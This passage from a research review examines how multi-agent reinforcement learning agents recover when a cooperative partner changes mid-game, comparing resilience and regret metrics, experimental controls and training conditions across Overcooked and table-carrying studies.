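| **Agent B** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The resilience score uses reward as the only indicator and 8 points every 50 steps as the reference. Agent A has F = 0 for 100 steps and G = 1 for 200, so it scores (300 + 0 + 200)/600 = 0.83. Agent B performs at 75% of the reference throughout and scores (300 + 225)/600 = 0.88.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
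|---|---|---|---|
| Average points per 50 steps after the switch | 5.3 | 6.0 | B |
| Time to reach the level the new partner allows | 100 steps | Never | A |
| Cooperative resilience | 0.83 | 0.88 | B |

Agent A's performance dips temporarily, while Agent B's never recovers. If play continued at the same rates, A would overtake B in total points 400 steps after the switch. B is therefore better if partners change often, and A is better if they stay longer.

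The score also depends on the choice of reference. The original resilience method would use the undisturbed game, in which the old partner stays and the agents earn 10 points every 50 steps. Even an agent that adjusted instantly would then score only 0.9, because the new partner is weaker than the old one.

### Why reward is not cooperation

In a fully cooperative game, a higher reward means the team did better, but in a social dilemma, reward and cooperation can move in opposite directions.

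When a partner in the prisoner's dilemma switches to permanent defection, the best response is to defect too, even though no cooperation then remains. An agent that keeps cooperating would score higher on a measure of how often it cooperates, but it would earn nothing.

If the new partner instead always cooperates, an agent can raise its own reward from 3 points to 4 by defecting, but the pair's total then falls from 6 to 4. Two defectors earn equal rewards, so equality is not a reliable sign of cooperation either. Researchers therefore need to report both players' rewards, along with how often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects.

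*Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) uses a measure that takes the new partner's behaviour into account. For a fixed number of rounds after a switch, it adds up

(expected reward from the best reply) − (agent's actual reward)

An agent that defects against a permanent defector has no regret by this measure. But the best reply is calculated for the current round only. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player who is cooperating earns 3 points, while defecting would earn 4, so the agent has a regret of 1 even though defecting would lose it more points later. The measure can therefore penalise sensible cooperation in repeated dilemmas.

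The same study also measured how well each method predicted the other player's actions after a switch. The method with the lowest regret did not make the most accurate predictions, so prediction accuracy is not a reliable substitute for measuring the agent's reward.

### The controls a switch experiment needs

A fall in reward after a switch can have several causes. Four controls help to separate them:

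| Control | Confound it removes |
|---|---|
| The new partner plays from the start | The new partner may be less capable, or harder for the agent to work with |
| The new partner takes over the game in progress, with the agent's memory cleared | The old partner may have left the game in a good or bad state |
| The old partner continues | Reward may have changed at that point anyway |
| The switch comes at random times | The agent may expect a switch at a certain time, or the switch may always interrupt the same part of a task |

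In a simulator, the experimenter can save the game when the partner changes and continue it in several ways, for example with the agent's memory cleared in one copy and intact in another.

Clearing the memory can itself harm performance, because an agent may never have started mid-game with an empty memory during training. Mon-Williams and colleagues randomised the starting state in training, which should reduce this problem. Clearing the agent's memory while the old partner continues would show how much of the problem remains, but the measured loss would also include the effect of losing useful knowledge about that partner.

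Random switch times matter in testing as well as training. Mon-Williams and colleagues varied the switch time in training but always tested their agent with a switch at step 300, the middle of the training range. The agent might have learned to expect a change around then. Tests at step 100 or step 500 would show whether it can also respond to an unexpected switch. Each test should allow the same number of steps after the switch, or agents will seem to recover less often from late switches because they have less time.

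## Which training conditions produce agents that recover

Five conditions could explain why some agents recover after a partner changes: memory, variety of training partners, practice with partner changes, influence over the partner, and how the network receives information about the partner. Agents that recover usually have several of these, so recovery alone doesn't show which of them mattered. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons that remove one condition and keep the rest.

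### A partner whose skills reverse

Mon-Williams and colleagues separately removed memory, variety and influence from a recurrent agent in Overcooked. Its partner had two networks, one for putting ingredients in pots and one for serving soup. The researchers varied how many steps the partner had to wait between actions on each task. They drew each waiting time from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps in training and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in tests, so that the agent met partners it had not trained with. The agent could not see the waiting times. At any step, it could tell its partner which task to work on.

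Three other agents each lacked one condition:

- One had no memory.
- One had a memory but trained with a single partner.
- One trained with the full variety of partners but could not choose its partner's task.

When partners stayed the same for the whole episode, the full agent earned more across five kitchens than the memoryless agent or the one trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving each partner the task that partner did faster.

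In the switch test described earlier, the partner's strengths reversed halfway through the episode, and soup production dropped and then rose again. Before the switch, the agent's hidden states roughly resembled those from games with a constant partner who was fast with ingredients. Afterwards, they resembled those from games with a constant partner who was fast at serving. This change is what one would expect if the agent had revised its estimate of its partner, although the hidden states may partly reflect the new division of tasks.

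This was a fairly easy change to recover from. The partner's two networks stayed the same and only their speeds changed, so the partner still did each task the same way. The agent could fix most of the problem with one action, assigning the other task. The test therefore shows that an agent can replace an outdated estimate, but not that it can adopt a new convention halfway through a game.

The researchers also had to tune the agent's speed so that the partner mattered. They made the agent wait 2 steps between actions, because faster agents learned to ignore their partners and slower ones struggled to learn at all. In each kitchen they trained five copies of the agent and kept only the one with the highest return, so the results don't show how reliably this training produces an agent that recovers.

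### Memory

The earlier figures of 9.43 soups per episode with a memory and 1.08 without came from "blind" agents, which perceived little beyond their own square. Their partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. A third blind agent, which had a memory but trained with only one partner, made 5.8 soups.

The agent trained with one partner had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet it made more than five times as many soups as the memoryless agent. So much of the benefit of memory here probably came from helping the agent find its way around the kitchen. Mon-Williams and colleagues report the switch test only for the full recurrent agent, so it's unclear how much worse a memoryless agent would do after a switch.

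The transformer in *CooT* has a longer memory. *CooT* first trained agents in pairs. One agent in each pair had a hidden preference, such as standing still, and the other learned the best response to it. The transformer then learned by imitation to predict the second agent's next action from recordings of five episodes with that partner. In tests its weights stay frozen, and it adapts because each new episode replaces the oldest one in its memory.

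Across five kitchens with unfamiliar partners, the transformer averaged 68.8 points. A memoryless network that learned to imitate the same best replies averaged 50.8, and a recurrent one that remembered the current episode averaged 52.9. Remembering the current episode therefore added little on average, although it raised the score from 9 to 22 in a kitchen with several recipes. The transformer differs from the recurrent imitator in both architecture and memory length, so memory may not explain all of its lead.

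The five-episode memory explains much of how the transformer recovers when its partner changes between episodes. By the sixth episode with a new partner, its memory contains nothing from the old one. In three of the six switches tested, the agent needed five or six episodes to recover, so it may have recovered simply because the episodes with the old partner had dropped out of its memory. In the other three, it needed only one or two. Either it gave more weight to recent episodes, which its training encouraged by randomly hiding older ones, or the new partner required much the same behaviour as the old one.

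A longer memory may not always be better. In one kitchen, the transformer's score rose from 33.9 with a one-episode memory to 41.1 with five episodes, then fell to 36.0 with seven. The researchers attribute the fall to outdated information, but it could be chance, because other runs with the five-episode memory averaged 38.3 in the same kitchen, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

### Variety of training partners

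The blind agents provide good evidence that training with varied partners helps. Of the two that had a memory, the one trained with varied partners made about 60% more soups than the one trained with a single partner.

Other evidence is harder to interpret because adding partners usually adds training data. In *CooT*, cutting the number of training partners from 36 to 12 lowered the transformer's score by 24%, from 38.3 to 29.1. Keeping all 36 partners but cutting the recorded games with each from 250 to 150 lowered it by 29%, to 27.4. The drop with fewer partners could therefore be due to less data rather than less variety.

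In *One Policy, Many Bodies*, Cao, An and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids of different builds to carry a table together, varying the number of bodies while keeping the training schedule the same. Teams of bodies not seen in training succeeded 78.0% of the time after training with 20 bodies and 89.8% after training with 320. Doubling the number again brought no further gain. However, each agent also has to control an unfamiliar body itself, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to move such a body rather than learning to work with a partner that has one.

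Varied training partners also don't help in every game. Rotating among partners trained with three different algorithms gave LeRoy and Kolb's agents no clear advantage. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* states that agents trained with a population of partners often have little ability to adapt beyond what they learned from those partners.

All these tests kept the same partner throughout each episode. They show that variety in training can prepare an agent to play with an unfamiliar partner, which it must do to recover from a replacement, but they don't show that variety helps the agent notice the replacement. In the social dilemma studied by Weis and colleagues, a mixed pool of partners did lead agents to infer whom they faced during play, but each partner also stayed for the whole episode.

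### The learning rule

The training algorithm might also affect how rigid an agent's conventions become. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, with Disco103, a meta-learned algorithm. Machine learning produced Disco103's rule for updating an agent's weights, using experience from single-agent games.

In one study, agents trained in a cramped Overcooked kitchen with a partner that was also learning, then played with ten unfamiliar partners. Four of these had learned by reinforcement, four by imitation, and two followed scripts.

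| | Score with own partner | Score with unfamiliar partners | Score with unfamiliar partners before any training | Time spent colliding with or blocking unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MAPPO** | 18.49 | 2.99 | 12.80 | 28.13% |
| **Disco103** | 2.81 | 9.96 | 13.34 | 12.77% |

Luo and Li conclude that agents trained with MAPPO learn rigid conventions, while those trained with Disco103 stay flexible. Consistent with this, MAPPO agents collided with their new partners more than twice as often as Disco103 agents did.

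But both kinds of agent did worse with unfamiliar partners after training than before it. Two scripted partners could make soup alone, and they scored about 64 with an untrained agent, 47.2 with a trained Disco103 agent and 11.5 with a trained MAPPO agent. Subtracting these two partners from the averages leaves about 0.6 points for Disco103 and 0.9 for MAPPO with the other eight, so Disco103's whole advantage comes from the two partners that could make soup alone.

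A simpler explanation is that the Disco103 agents interfered less because they had learned less. With their own partners, they delivered only about one soup every seven games. Comparing the two algorithms when their agents score equally with their own partners would help distinguish flexibility from lack of learning.

A navigation game comes closer to that comparison, because after long training the two algorithms earned similar returns with their own partners (1.83 for Disco103 and 1.74 for MAPPO). With unfamiliar partners, Disco103's return rose slightly more over training (by 1.38, against 1.25 for MAPPO), but MAPPO agents completed the task in 95% of games and Disco103 agents in only 46%. It is therefore hard to say which algorithm produced more adaptable agents.

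These partner changes came between episodes, so they measure dependence on a familiar partner and not recovery during play.

### Practice with switches

An agent trained with partner switches should learn to watch for them. Genewein and colleagues' sequence predictors support this, because they learned to expect whatever pattern of change they had trained on. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that their agent recovered after such training, but they did not compare it with an agent trained without switches.

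Their appendix lists two sets of recurrent agents with varied partners, one for the ordinary tests and one for the switch test. The first set trained without changes in the partner's speeds, so it could have provided most of the missing comparison, but the paper reports no switch results for it. The comparison would have been imperfect because those agents trained on 400-step episodes instead of 600-step ones.

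Several other agents adjusted to a partner change without practicing with switches in training. Each training example for the transformer in *CooT* came from a single partner, so its memory never mixed two partners until the test. Fastap most likely trained with the same teammates throughout each episode, yet its performance fell much less than that of other methods when teammates changed.

These agents had another mechanism that kept old evidence from dominating. The transformer drops old episodes automatically, and Fastap's training favours recognising teammates from very little evidence. In TALENTS, the fixed-share rule limits how certain the agent can become. An ordinary recurrent network has no such mechanism built in, apart from the limited range of its hidden state. It has to learn when to discard old information, so it may need practice with switches more than the other agents do.

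Luo and Li also changed partners halfway through training, by resetting the partner's network in every run. The partner then either went on learning from games with the agent or learned from separate games, and the choice made almost no difference. Because no run kept the original partner, the experiment can't show whether meeting a new partner during training helps.

### Influence over the partner

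An agent has more reason to learn about its partner if it can use what it learns. This fits the classifier test described earlier. When Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent could not choose its partner's task, its hidden states revealed less about the partner's speeds than when it could, and less even than those of the agent trained with only one partner.

This suggests that influence mattered more than variety for what the agents stored, but the agents also saw different evidence. The partner of the agent without influence changed tasks halfway through the game, so the agent could not observe its partner's speed at the second task during the first half. The classifiers measured only what an agent stored, and the researchers did not test whether an agent without influence recovers from a switch.

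Control over a partner's task isn't always necessary. Training with varied partners helped the blind agents, even though their partners only prepared ingredients and there were no tasks to divide. Control isn't always enough either, since agents that acted too quickly learned to ignore partners they could direct. Control may help mainly because it makes knowledge of the partner useful. If so, other games in which the best action depends on the partner should have the same effect.

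An agent can also influence how its partner learns. In the long navigation runs, Luo and Li removed this influence by letting the partner learn from separate games. Disco103 agents then completed the task with unfamiliar partners 56% of the time, up from 46%. In Overcooked, the same change made them do worse with unfamiliar partners.

### How information about the partner enters the network

An agent can infer what its partner is like from past play, or it can be given a description. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They trained one network to compress an agent's own history into a short description of its teammates, and a second to predict from that description what the teammates saw and did. Agents that used the description did better with unfamiliar teammates than agents without it. The team did not change during an episode.

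A compressed description of past play can also lower an agent's performance. *CooT* reports an experiment in which a recurrent agent, trained with partners whose preferences were hidden, received a summary of recent episodes as an extra input. Its average score fell from 56.2 to 40.2, and a search for better settings did not fix the problem. The paper suggests that the summary may have recorded every feature of past play equally and blurred the few that mattered for coordination. The transformer, which reads the full recordings, scored 68.8, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression because the transformer learned by imitation and the recurrent agents learned by reinforcement.

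In Cao and colleagues' table-carrying agents, each agent's network directly receives a separate block of numbers for every teammate. The block covers the teammate's position, its movement over the last fraction of a second, the part of the table it should hold and a description of its body. The network can take in any number of these blocks. It reads them afresh 30 times a second and has almost no memory that could go out of date.

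During training, every team kept the same members for the whole episode. The researchers then added or removed an agent while a team was carrying a table, without retraining. In one game, a fourth agent entered three seconds after the start and gripped the table at about six seconds. The other three moved around the edge to make room, and the four set the table down together at about 15 seconds. In another game, one of five carriers let go after 6.7 seconds and walked away. The remaining four spread out and delivered the table at about 17 seconds. No agent fell in either game.

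These are two demonstrations, without a success rate. All the carriers ran the same policy, so a newcomer already shared the team's conventions, and the network's input included who was on the team. The carriers therefore did not have to detect the change or work with a stranger, which are two of the hardest parts of a partner replacement.

The descriptions also have to be accurate. In tests with fixed teams, Cao and colleagues gave each agent a teammate's body description in place of its own, and the success rate fell from 93.0% to 71.2%. Agents trained without any body descriptions succeeded 80.5% of the time, so a wrong description was worse than none, although those agents had learned to manage without one. An agent that relies on an outdated description of its partner might have the same problem.

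### The explanations compared

| Explanation | Comparison that supports it | Result that counts against it | Confound that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory** | Mon-Williams and colleagues' blind agents made 9.43 soups with a memory and 1.08 without | Cao and colleagues' carriers adjusted to a changed team with almost no memory | Memory also helps an agent find its way around, and the memoryless agent has no reported switch test |
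| **Variety of training partners** | Blind recurrent agents made 9.43 soups after training with varied partners and 5.8 after training with one | Rotating partners gave LeRoy and Kolb's agents no clear advantage | More partners often means more data, and the tests kept each partner for the whole episode |
| **Practice with switches** | None directly; Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent recovered after practice, but without a comparison | The transformer in *CooT* recovered without practice | The transformer drops old episodes automatically, while an ordinary recurrent network does not |
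| **Influence over the partner** | Hidden states revealed less about the partner when the agent could not choose its task | Blind agents benefited from varied partners without any tasks to assign | The agents saw different evidence, and the classifiers did not measure recovery |
| **How the partner enters the network** | Cao and colleagues' carriers read the team afresh at every step and kept going when its members changed | Adding a compressed summary of past play lowered a recurrent agent's score in *CooT* | The carriers shared one policy and knew who was on the team |
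| **The learning rule** | In Luo and Li's kitchen, Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners and MAPPO 2.99 | Untrained agents scored about 13 with the same partners | Disco103 agents had learned much less, so they may simply have interfered less |
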